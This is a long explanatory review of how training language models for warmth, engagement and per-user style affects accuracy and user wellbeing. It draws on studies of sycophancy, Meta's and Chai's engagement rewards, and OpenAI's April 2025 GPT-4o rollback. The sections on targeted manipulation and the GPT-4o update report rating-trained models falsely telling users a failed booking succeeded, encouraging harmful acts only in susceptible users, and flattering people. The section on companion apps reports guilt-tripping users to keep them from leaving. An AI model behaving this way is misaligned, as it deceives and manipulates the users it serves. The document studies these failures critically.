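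The distinction may not matter much to a developer who builds a warm model by having another model rewrite its training data, because the errors will appear whichever way they arise. It matters more for the general claim that warmth itself makes models less accurate, which the experiment supports less firmly.

### Company training and newer models

Large developers combine SFT with preference training and reinforcement learning, and can reward accuracy in the same run. Ibrahim and colleagues, who used only SFT on a few thousand rewritten answers, acknowledge this but argue that many makers of companion and counselling apps will use similarly simple fine-tuning.

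SFT also has a large influence in at least one fuller training process. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, after successive stages of training. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and in every case the community had decided that they had. The rate at which the model validated the poster rose from 4.7% before SFT to 62.0% after it, even though this training did not specifically aim for warmth. However, validating someone is not the same as making a factual error, and the model before SFT was too unfinished to give usable verdicts.

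There is less evidence on reinforcement learning. Shi and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-7B, with a reward based mainly on another model's ratings of empathy. The model's score for answers to counselling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Its accuracy on TriviaQA and its honesty score on MASK, the test from which Disinfo comes, each fell by about six points. Its TruthfulQA score didn't change, and its MedQA score rose by two points. This was one run on one small model, so it shows only that the trade-off can also appear with reinforcement learning.

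All five models in the *Nature* study date from 2024. The newer models that Shi and colleagues tested are from 2025 and are much smaller than the leading systems of 2026. The size of the effect in current flagship models is therefore unknown. It may well be smaller, since GPT-4o lost far less accuracy than Qwen-32b in the published plots. But Ibrahim and colleagues found some loss in every model they tried, so a developer would be unwise to assume that a newer model loses none without running the same test.

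### Training warmth and accuracy together

The simplest remedy is to tell the model when to be warm. Shi and colleagues compared several system prompts on two models. Counselling scores are out of 5.

| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA | GPT-4o-mini, counselling | Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-8B, counselling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 73.2% | 3.67 | 74.3% | 3.47 |
| Always warm | 62.0% | 4.34 | 57.9% | 4.67 |
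| Warm for emotional topics only | 74.6% | 3.35 | 79.5% | 3.64 |
| Accuracy first, warmth second | 73.0% | 3.79 | 79.9% | 3.78 |

The last two prompts preserved accuracy but lost most of the warmth. When told to save its warmth for emotional topics, GPT-4o-mini became less empathetic than with the plain prompt, apparently because it applied "do not add unnecessary warmth" to counselling questions too. Part of the 11-point loss on TriviaQA may come from exact-match scoring, which can mark a correct answer wrong when it is worded in a friendlier way.

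Shi and colleagues then tried to train their three small models to make the distinction. They collected 4,803 examples from sources that resembled the tests and assigned each source a tone: direct for mathematics, logic and law, firm for correcting users, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support. A comparison set used the same questions with warm answers throughout.

Even the uniformly warm set did little harm to factual recall. Llama's scores on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA stayed the same, so warmth need not reduce factual accuracy much if the training examples suit the task. But on the honesty benchmark MASK, which includes requests such as writing an article to prove that the moon landing was a hoax, warm training lowered scores by 23 points in Llama, 9 in Qwen3 and 13 in DeepSeek. Training on the mixed tones changed them by −8, +20 and −6 points respectively.

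The questions are the same in that comparison, and warm training is still worse in all three models. This result fits the *Nature* paper better than the title of Shi and colleagues' paper would suggest. Some of the difference could come from content rather than tone, because an answer written to be firm is likely to contain more corrections. The mixed tones didn't eliminate sycophancy, as Llama's rate of resisting the user's view rose only from 3.7% to 9.6%.

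Other researchers have looked for warmth inside the model by estimating a direction for it in the numbers that represent a text, as Fein and colleagues did for length. Adding a multiple of that direction to those numbers, known as steering, strengthens the trait. If the directions for warmth and sycophancy have an angle θ between them, moving a distance *k* towards warmth also moves the model *k* cos θ towards sycophancy. At 60 degrees, the model would move half as far towards sycophancy as towards warmth.

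*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) found that the directions for warmth and sycophancy were correlated, and that steering against sycophancy made the model less warm. Steering towards warmth at the same time didn't make up for this, even when the shared part was subtracted to leave a warmth direction at right angles to sycophancy. The two traits seem to overlap in ways that a single direction for each doesn't capture.

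More hopefully, *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports training that made models both safer and warmer than they were at the start, but all of them became modestly less accurate on MMLU.

It may be easier to handle facts and tone separately. In Luo and colleagues' method, a doctor supplies the facts and a model edits only the tone. With explicit limits on what it could change, the model kept 99% of the doctor's facts on the 14 questions that needed no patient records, and 93% of the facts in its edited replies came from the doctor. Across the full set of questions, LLM judges rated the edited replies more empathetic than the doctors' own more than 90% of the time. The method needs a correct answer to start from, which a chatbot answering alone can't guarantee.

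Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that warm models are less accurate because, in much human writing, people who want to seem warm avoid contradicting each other. To counter this, they suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists.

### When comfort is what the user needs

Users sometimes need support rather than facts. If someone writes on the night before a funeral that they don't know how to get through tomorrow, a list of the stages of a funeral service would be accurate but useless. It would be worth accepting a few extra errors on trivia questions to have a model that handled this well.

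Luo and colleagues cite medical research linking empathy to patients' trust, satisfaction and adherence to advice. Those studies concern human doctors, so they don't prove that a model's warmth has the same benefits. People do seem to like a model's warmth, with reservations, judging by the title of *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026).

People often want comfort and facts in the same message, as when a frightened patient asks whether a symptom is serious. The warm models in the *Nature* study did worst when users expressed sadness, so a system that switched to a warm model whenever the user sounded sad would use that model when it was least reliable.

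Emotional messages can also reduce the accuracy of a model that nobody has trained to be warm, so avoiding warmth training doesn't fully solve the problem. When Shi and colleagues added an emotional sentence to medical questions, the ordinary Llama model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed the user to crisis services instead of answering. The version trained on warm answers to suitable questions fell only from 53% to 49%.

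## Training for engagement

Someone who finds comfort in a chatbot the night before a funeral may talk to it for an hour and return the next week. The developer can record the length of the conversation and the return visit, but these records don't show whether the conversations helped.

Many styles can produce engagement. A joke, a compliment or a closing question may keep someone typing, and so may an answer so muddled that the user has to ask again. A reward for warmth at least requires answers that raters find warm, but a reward for engagement can train the model into any style that keeps users typing. The developer finds out which style by reading the model's answers after training.

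It is hard to guess in advance which style will get more engagement. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) compares the changes language models make when told to write answers that will get more engagement with the answers that real users engaged with. The models added claims, evidence and step-by-step justification. Real engagement was associated more with feeling and expressive writing, and had a weak negative association with explicit reasoning.

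### Four things that engagement can mean

- Approval of one answer is a thumbs-up, a heart or a star rating.
- Length of conversation is usually the number of messages a user sends in one session.
- Return visits are whether the user comes back the next day or the next month.
- Benefit is whether the user is better off for having used the model. Records of clicks and messages don't contain this.

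Some invented cases show how far they can come apart.

| What happens | Approval | Messages | Next visit | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reply fixes the user's router | None, the user just leaves | 1 | In three months | Large |
| Five replies fail to fix it | Thumbs-down | 6 | Never | None |
| The model tells a user who started a quarrel that they were right | Thumbs-up | 15 | Next day | Possibly negative |
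| The model suggests an apology, which ends the quarrel | None | 3 | In a month | Large |

Judged by messages alone, the failed repair beats the successful one.

The exact definition of a measure matters too. Meta's researchers use two in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), an account of how they tuned the company's character chatbots. "Breadth" is the average share of the test period's time slots in which a user was active. "Depth" is the average amount of engagement among users who were active at all:

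$$\text{depth} = \frac{\text{total engagement of all users}}{\text{number of users with any engagement}}$$

Suppose 50 users send 10 messages each and another 50 send 50 each, so depth is 30 messages per user. If a new model drives away the lighter users, depth rises to 50 even though total messages fall from 3,000 to 2,500. Breadth would also fall, which is a good reason to report both.

### Rewarding longer conversations

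Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used its logs to train reward models. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation after a reply, another whether the user would press the button for a different reply, and a third whether the user would continue without pressing it. The chatbot wrote four replies to each message, and the app sent the one that a reward model scored highest. The team didn't retrain the chatbot itself.

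They gave each version to a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared the results with those of the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10% of users would have been active on day 30 anyway, the best result would raise that to about 13%. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points.

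The reward for continuing the conversation produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in return visits. Perhaps people come back to an app that seldom gives them a bad reply, and a reply can prolong a conversation without being good. Consistent with this, a reward model trained to recognise replies with at least three stars out of four lengthened conversations by about 10%, while one trained to recognise four-star replies had no clear effect.

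Irvine and colleagues also found that engagement can fall without any change to the wording of replies. Making users wait one extra second shortened conversations by 3%, and two extra seconds by 6%.

### Rewarding hearts

Users of Meta's general assistant can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Meta's researchers trained a reward model to predict these hearts. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with this reward alongside their usual rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions in live use, with at least a million user messages for each.

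| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in rate of hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

(The weights on helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 throughout.)

The model learned the goodbyes because many users give a heart as they leave. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to have received one. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye for no reason, and did so repeatedly when a user typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Rewarding approval had trained the model to end conversations, whereas Chai's reward was meant to keep them going.

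Replies also became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Their average length changed by no more than 2%, because the team had checked beforehand that the reward model didn't favour long replies. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model also gave lower scores to some proper refusals, since people rarely give a heart to a refusal. Safety scores fell in both versions.

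Users gave hearts to only about one reply in 1,000 to begin with, so the aggressive version's 28% rise was an increase from roughly 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 replies.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with return visits. Among new users, giving hearts at a rate ten percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. But people who already like an assistant may both give more hearts and come back more often. The live test measured whether training on hearts produced more hearts, so it doesn't show whether the training increased return visits.

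### Fifteen versions of a companion

Nie and colleagues took on the harder task of getting people to use Meta's characters on more days and for longer. Their main reward came from trained annotators' judgments of which replies were more engaging. After each release they collected new conversations, updated the reward model and trained the next version. In week-long tests on real users, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch did better than the model they replaced. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

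The exception, version 12, had almost no effect on breadth and lowered depth by 2.9%. The reward model trained on users' conversations scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, an unusually high rate, but a reward model trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. Version 12 had overfitted to the first reward model. It also used far more emojis. The team afterwards treated any win rate above 65% as a warning.

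They had also tried predicting users' behaviour directly, from signs such as a thumbs-up or a further message within ten minutes. They judged these predictions unsuitable as a reward for reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

1. Users often ignored a helpful clarifying question and gave the thumbs-up to the full answer that followed, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions.
2. Many thumbs-up came at the end of a conversation, among thanks and good wishes, so the predictor favoured flattery.
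3. Some activities, such as romantic role-play, had very different rates of approval from others, so the predictor could score the activity and ignore the quality of the reply.
4. The predictor gave too much weight to how happy the user had seemed before the reply.

They used the predictions only to help choose example answers for SFT.

No single style explains the gains. Over the 15 versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, preachy replies became less common, and refusals of harmless requests from real users fell from over 20% to under 5%. Average reply length hardly changed. Some of the gain had little to do with wording, since letting characters send pictures on request raised breadth by 1.7%.

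Models sometimes kept using a style after it was removed from the reward. In one experiment, researchers deleted all emojis from each reply before the reward model scored it, but the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The model was copying emojis from earlier in the conversation.

The training may have made the model less capable. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a hard mathematics test and 66.6% on a coding test, while the Llama model it started from scored 68.0% and 86.0%. Training on character chat could have caused these drops whatever the reward. A week-long test also can't show whether users grow tired of a character, or too attached to one, after three months.

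### Treating some users differently

Averages can also hide what happens to a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small open models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the model tried to make a booking with a tool that returned an error. The simulated users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

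In another setting, users talked about personal problems, and a minority approved of replies that encouraged them to do something harmful. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

To see why so small a group is enough, suppose a harmful reply raises a susceptible user's rating by one point and lowers every other user's by one point.

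| Policy | Effect on the average rating |
|---|---|
| Harmful replies to everyone | 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 |
| Harmful replies to susceptible users only | +0.02 |

Training rewards a model for giving harmful replies to the minority of users who rate them highly, however small that minority is, if the model can tell which users they are. Otherwise, the majority's low ratings discourage such replies.

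Ordinary tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the change when 2% of users were susceptible. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the lies, but the trained model learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues decided in advance what the susceptible ones would reward. They also usually gave the model a description hinting at each user's character, although they report that the result didn't depend on the exact description. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often this behaviour occurs in real products. It does show that training on ratings can produce the behaviour without anyone intending it, and that a good average rating is no evidence of its absence.

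### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked like an improvement when tested alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' feedback probably increased the shift towards sycophancy.

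To see how an extra reward can do this, suppose a frank answer scores one point higher than a flattering one on the main reward, but the flattering answer scores two points higher on predicted thumbs-up.

| Weight on main reward | Weight on thumbs | Lead of the frank answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

The flattering answer scores higher overall once thumbs ratings have more than a third of the weight. In the last row, this happens even though the main reward favours the frank one and has the larger weight.

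Lambert suspects that the reward from users' ratings was too easy to exploit. He also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. For example, someone asking about their own quarrel has a stake in who was right, while a paid labeller comparing two answers to the question does not.

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. The new model did well on its standard tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new model while others kept the old one, and those with the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were mostly worried about tone. OpenAI relied on the positive test results and released the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

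The A/B test was a weak check on the training because both relied on much of the same information. OpenAI says such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, among other things. A model that had learned to earn thumbs-up by flattering people would do well on at least the ratings. The testers' unease was one of the few signals that came from a different source.

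By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release, to test for sycophancy, and to give more weight to testers' impressions.

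Both accounts come from OpenAI, which describes its explanation as an early assessment. The company didn't publish the weights or a version trained without the reward based on users' thumbs ratings, so nobody outside it can tell how much of the flattery came from that reward.

People disagreed about what the episode showed about OpenAI's aims. Semafor's *ChatGPT's latest model 'noticeably more sycophantic'* (2025) reports that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz accused OpenAI of "optimizing for engagement". Lambert says that a surprising number of well-respected people in AI thought the change was deliberate, but he considers it a failure of training and testing. Mowshowitz's charge is accurate if engagement means approval, since OpenAI says it added a reward for approval. OpenAI's posts contain no evidence that it rewarded the model for longer conversations or return visits.

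### What flattery and heavy use do to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested flattery on people in two randomised experiments, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In one, 804 participants read about a quarrel and imagined being the person whom online readers had judged to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either took their side or didn't. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The differences below are between the sycophantic and non-sycophantic models, on scales from 1 to 7.

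| | Imagined quarrel | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 (62%) | +1.04 (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 (28%) | −0.49 (10%) |
| Rated quality of the replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and said they were more likely to use it again, even though they became less willing to apologise or put things right. They may have been less willing partly because the sycophantic model mentioned the other person less often.

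Participants were randomly assigned to a model, so the model caused the difference. The difference is more clearly a harm in the imagined quarrels, where outsiders had agreed who was at fault, than in the real conflicts, where some participants may have been right not to apologise. Both experiments compared a flattering model with a franker one, so they don't show how either compares with getting no advice. Participants answered questions only straight after the conversation, so the experiments don't show who later apologised or used the model again.

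Chatbots can use emotional manipulation as well as flattery to keep users talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 replies that six popular companion apps gave to goodbyes. It found that 37% used an emotional tactic to keep the user there, such as making them feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss. GPT-4o wrote the users' side of these conversations, so the study did not observe real users leaving.

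The researchers then tested such replies in experiments with 3,300 American adults. Participants who got them engaged up to 14 times as much after saying goodbye as those who didn't. They stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The replies also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app. A developer who measured only the length of conversations could therefore count a tactic as a success even though it made people less likely to return.

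The 14-fold figure is the largest effect, and a multiple can be large when the baseline is close to zero. It is also impossible to tell from the apps' replies alone where the tactic came from. A company may have written it into the instructions, rewarded it in training, or started from a model trained on many scenes in which one character begs another to stay.

The main evidence on effects over weeks is a trial by MIT and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or the person's own choice).

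People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the trial lonelier, spent less time with other people, and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after adjusting for their starting scores. The coefficients were 0.03 for loneliness (on a scale of 1 to 4), −0.05 for time with others (0 to 5), and 0.10 for dependence (1 to 5). If these are per minute of daily use, which is how the paper plots them, ten extra minutes a day were associated with about 0.3 points more loneliness and one point more dependence.

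However, the researchers didn't assign people to heavy or light use. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more, and the starting scores couldn't account for that. The average participant used it for only 5.3 minutes a day, so the results for heavy use depend on relatively few people. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the slight fall in average loneliness over the four weeks could be due to the season or the holidays rather than ChatGPT.

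People used the chatbot longest with the expressive voice, at 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. Yet at equal amounts of use, people with the expressive voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. This is some evidence that an engaging manner need not be harmful in itself. It is weaker than it looks, because comparing people at equal amounts of use leaves out any harm from the extra time the voice led them to spend. The advantage of both voices disappeared among the people who used the chatbot most.

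### What developers say they optimise for

In its account of the April update, OpenAI says it considers several things when choosing rewards, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the company's published rules for its models, which explicitly discourage sycophancy. After rolling the update back, OpenAI said in 2025 that it would change how it used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but it did not define long-term satisfaction or give a way to measure it.

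Meta's documents treat engagement differently depending on the product. Nie and colleagues say they optimise their characters for engagement, within safety rules. Han and colleagues, writing about the general assistant, treat users' heart reactions as a proxy for satisfaction and warn against using them without separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. Irvine and colleagues say retention is often the measure companies most want to improve, and consider it the right one for a chatbot meant to entertain.

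Lambert reports that the leading people he spoke to who train models' behaviour weren't thinking about user retention at all. His account is second-hand and dates from May 2025. The people who train a model also may not decide which version the company releases.

### Does engagement show that users are getting what they want?

A company could defend training for engagement with a short argument:

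1. People choose what they value.
2. Their use and ratings reveal those choices.
3. So a model optimised for use and ratings serves its users.

There is a good case that people choose what they value. Adults spend evenings on novels and football without having to prove that it does them good, and someone who enjoys talking to a fictional pirate doesn't owe anyone an explanation. The goodbye experiments are harder to reconcile with this view, because people stayed out of anger or curiosity and resented it. A defender can reply that choices made under such pressure shouldn't count, and that most use involves no such pressure.

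Cheng and colleagues' results are harder to dismiss. Nobody pressured the participants, and they preferred the flattering model. But they chose replies that seemed good, probably without knowing that those replies would make them less willing to mend the relationship. If only informed choices count, anyone making this defence has to show that users know how a model's style affects them, and researchers seem to be only beginning to find that out.

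The claim that use and ratings reveal people's choices is weakened because these signals disagree. Chai's users talked longest with one version and came back most to another. Meta's users gave more hearts to a model that kept trying to end the conversation. Combining the signals worked at Chai, where the reward model that predicted both whether users would continue and whether they would accept the reply had the best retention. Return visits also have the advantage of including every user, even the great majority who never press a heart.

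A company can't tell from return visits alone why someone keeps using a model. One user may come back every day because the model is good at fixing spreadsheets, and another because a day without it is distressing. To tell them apart, the company would have to ask users about dependence, as Fang and colleagues did.

Even if use and ratings are a fair guide to what people value in current models, a model trained to raise them won't necessarily serve people better, because training reinforces whatever raises those measures. Hearts were a reasonable sign of a good reply until Meta trained on them, and the model learned to say "bye" because doing so earned hearts. A defender can answer that developers know about this problem and can limit how strongly they optimise. Han and colleagues' moderate version gained hearts with a small loss of helpfulness, and Nie and colleagues recovered from version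 12 by limiting how far they pushed the reward.

Those precautions protect engagement better than they protect users. Nie and colleagues could tell that version 12 had failed because engagement fell. If it had raised engagement by making people more dependent, it would have passed the same test. Detecting that kind of failure requires a measure of benefit that is not used in training. A company could randomly assign some users to the more engaging version and others to the plainer one, then ask both groups three months later whether the advice had worked, how they were getting on with the people around them, and whether they wished they had used the model less.

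## Fitting style to the individual user: methods, drift and misuse

Training for engagement aims for one style that suits users on average, while personalization fits a model's behaviour to each user through settings, memory or a learned profile. One user can get a two-word answer about rice and another a paragraph on cooling it. The simplest methods add a few sentences to the prompt and the deepest change the network's activations as it generates text, but all of them can change more than style.

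### Presets and written instructions

ChatGPT users can choose a personality from a menu. In September 2026, OpenAI offered a default and six alternatives: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. OpenAI says the choice affects only how ChatGPT communicates, not its abilities or safety rules. The personality shouldn't carry over into everything the model writes, so a user who chose Friendly and asks for Python code should get ordinary code.

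ChatGPT gained finer style controls in December 2025, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. Users can ask for more or less warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists.

Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills* describes the removal of three of Claude's preset styles (Concise, Explanatory and Formal). A fourth, Learning, is still available as a "skill" that users can add to their accounts. Users can also describe the tone and format they want in instructions that apply to every conversation.

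OpenAI intends its personalities to change the style of a reply but not its substance, yet in its own examples the substance changes slightly. When one user asks whether they are overthinking an unanswered message, the Friendly reply begins "Probably", while the Efficient reply says the user can't conclude anything without more data. In another example, the question is whether ants farm fungi, and only the Quirky reply adds that ants were already doing so in the time of the dinosaurs.

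OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* has a similar example about preparing for a job interview. The less warm reply recommends researching the company and confirming the logistics, which the warmer one doesn't mention. OpenAI says the "less warm" setting keeps the same length and completeness, but doesn't say the same about "more warm". These are single replies chosen to illustrate tone, so they can't show how often a setting changes the advice.

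An instruction's effect depends on what else is in the prompt. OpenAI warns that a saved memory, such as a preference for serious replies, may weaken or override a playful personality. Models can also apply an instruction too broadly, as GPT-4o-mini did when Shi and colleagues told it to be warm only on emotional topics.

### Training a model to follow dials

An instruction to be "fairly funny" leaves the model to guess how funny that is. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, trained models at the chip company Nvidia to follow numbers instead:

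1. They trained one model to predict people's ratings of an answer. The ratings covered seven attributes, including quality, humour, creativity and toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 9.
2. That model labelled a larger collection of answers that had no such ratings.
3. They fine-tuned a second model on the answers, giving it each question together with the answer's labels.
4. They had the second model write new answers with quality set to 9, labelled those answers too, and trained the model on them.

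The third step is ordinary SFT, except that the model sees the labels *v* as well as the question *x* before it writes the answer *y*:

$$\max_{\phi} \sum_{t} \ln P_\phi(y_t \mid x, v, y_{<t})$$

φ stands for the model's parameters, and *y* with the subscript <*t* for the tokens already written. The model can learn from bad answers as well as good ones because it learns the bad ones as examples of low quality. When the model is in use, someone fills in the labels they want.

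With GPT-4 as judge, adding the labels to the same training data raised the model's score from 79.7% to 96.2% of ChatGPT 3.5's. More data and the later steps raised it to 104.2%. Length bias may account for some of the final result, since the model's answers averaged 1,906 characters and ChatGPT's averaged 1,193. Human volunteers also preferred the model to ChatGPT, but less strongly than GPT-4 did, with an estimated win rate of 59% compared with 66%.

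Dong and colleagues demonstrated the humour dial on only two prompts. Asked for a joke, the model told one with humour set to 9. At 6 or lower it replied "I don't know any jokes", which was untrue. Dong and colleagues think this could suit a chatbot that has to stay formal, but such a chatbot could decline without making a false claim about itself. Asked for a good way to spend a day, the model listed activities at low settings. At 6 it added a reminder to brush your teeth, and at 9 it answered "By spending it with you, of course!" At that setting, the dial changed the model's apparent relationship with the user as well as the amount of humour.

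The ratings behind SteerLM did not cover length or correctness. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) covers both. About 200 people rated 37,000 answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Verbosity here means the amount of detail, so the label covers useful length as well as padding.

Turning up the verbosity dial raised the average answer length from 422 to 1,125 characters. Turning up the complexity dial raised the reading level only from 8.5 to 9.1 US school grades, but it also changed the content. For example, the simple answer about gravity describes a force that pulls everything together, and the complex answer adds the curvature of spacetime.

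Wang and colleagues also retrained the model several times, leaving out one label each time. TruthfulQA here measures how much probability the model gives to the true options in a fixed set of answers, so the length of the model's writing can't affect the score.

| Labels used in training | TruthfulQA | Average answer (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 56.1% | 1,193 |
| All except verbosity | 52.2% | 1,022 |
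| All except correctness | 54.7% | 1,175 |
| All except helpfulness | 57.5% | 1,086 |

Leaving out the verbosity label reduced truthfulness more than leaving out the correctness label did. The differences are small and may be partly due to chance, but they don't support the idea that each label controls only the trait it names. The table also doesn't show how accuracy changes when a user adjusts the verbosity setting on a finished model. Testing that would require comparing accuracy at the lowest and highest settings.

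Dials are likely to interfere with one another because the model learns what "verbosity 4" means from answers with that label, and it picks up whatever else those answers have in common. If most of the long answers in the data are also formal, asking for a longer answer will also make it more formal. Unusual combinations are harder still, because the model may have seen few answers that were very funny, very short and completely correct.

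SteerLM's results may also depend on how developers implement it. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its version of SteerLM moved far from its starting model and had very high perplexity, which suggests unnatural text. That version differed from the original in several ways, and the HelpSteer model had low perplexity in Wang and colleagues' tests.

### Adding up separate rewards

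Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, trained reward models that give each answer five scores instead of a single one, covering the five HelpSteer attributes. Separate scores make it possible to give each user a different total:

$$R_u(x,y) = \sum_k w_{u,k}\, r_k(x,y)$$

Here *r* with the subscript *k* is the score for one attribute, and *w* is the weight that user *u* gives it.

Suppose Priya wants short answers and doesn't care about jokes, while Tom likes jokes and doesn't mind length. Both give correctness a weight of 1. Priya weights verbosity at −0.5 and humour at 0, and Tom weights verbosity at 0 and humour at 1. The question is again how long cooked rice keeps.

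| Answer | Correctness | Verbosity | Humour | Priya's total | Tom's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "One day" | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| One day, with advice on cooling | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2.5 | 4 |
| One day, then it's a biology project | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 6 |
| One day, or a week with a cast-iron stomach | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 5 |

Priya gets the brief answer and Tom gets the biology project. If the developer averaged their weights and gave both users the same answer, the biology project would score highest, with 4.75 points, and Priya would get a joke she didn't want.

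But a weighted sum doesn't protect correctness. If Tom raises his weight on humour to 2, the biology project answer scores 8 and the cast-iron stomach answer scores 9, so he now gets the misleading one. He asked only for more humour, but a high enough weight on humour can outweigh any error. A minimum correctness score prevents this. If the system first discards every answer that scores below 3 for correctness, Tom can turn humour up as far as he likes and still get the right time limit, provided the correctness score is reliable.

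A developer could apply the weights in training, either by training a separate model for each set of weights or by teaching one model to follow any set it is given. It is cheaper to have the model write several answers and send the user the one with the highest weighted total. Chai's app chose answers this way, but with the same scorer for every user.

Separate scores may also reduce length bias, because a reward model that has to predict verbosity is less likely to confuse it with quality. Wang and colleagues' new ratings helped, because the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness was only 0.06, down from 0.26 in the first HelpSteer.

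The scores are still only as clear as the ratings they come from. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, raters reached 0.79 for helpfulness but only 0.55 for verbosity, even after the team removed about half of the annotations. Trained raters therefore couldn't fully agree on what a user requests by setting verbosity to 3.

### Steering the model's internal numbers

Steering, which researchers have tried with warmth, leaves both the prompt and the weights alone. It changes the model's activations, which are the numbers it calculates at each token:

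$$a' = a + \alpha\,\theta$$

Here *a* is the activation, θ is a direction associated with some trait, and α is the strength. In principle, the user could adjust α with a slider.

Steering a model is harder when a user wants several traits at once. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, give the example of someone who asks how immigration has harmed the job market. A model steered only towards helpfulness may accept the premise that immigration has done harm, while one steered only away from bias may refuse to answer. Adding both steering directions at every token can let one dominate or steer the model too strongly.

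Their remedy is a "gate" for each trait, a number between 0 and 1 that the method calculates afresh for every token:

$$a' = a + \sum_t G_t(a)\,\theta_t$$

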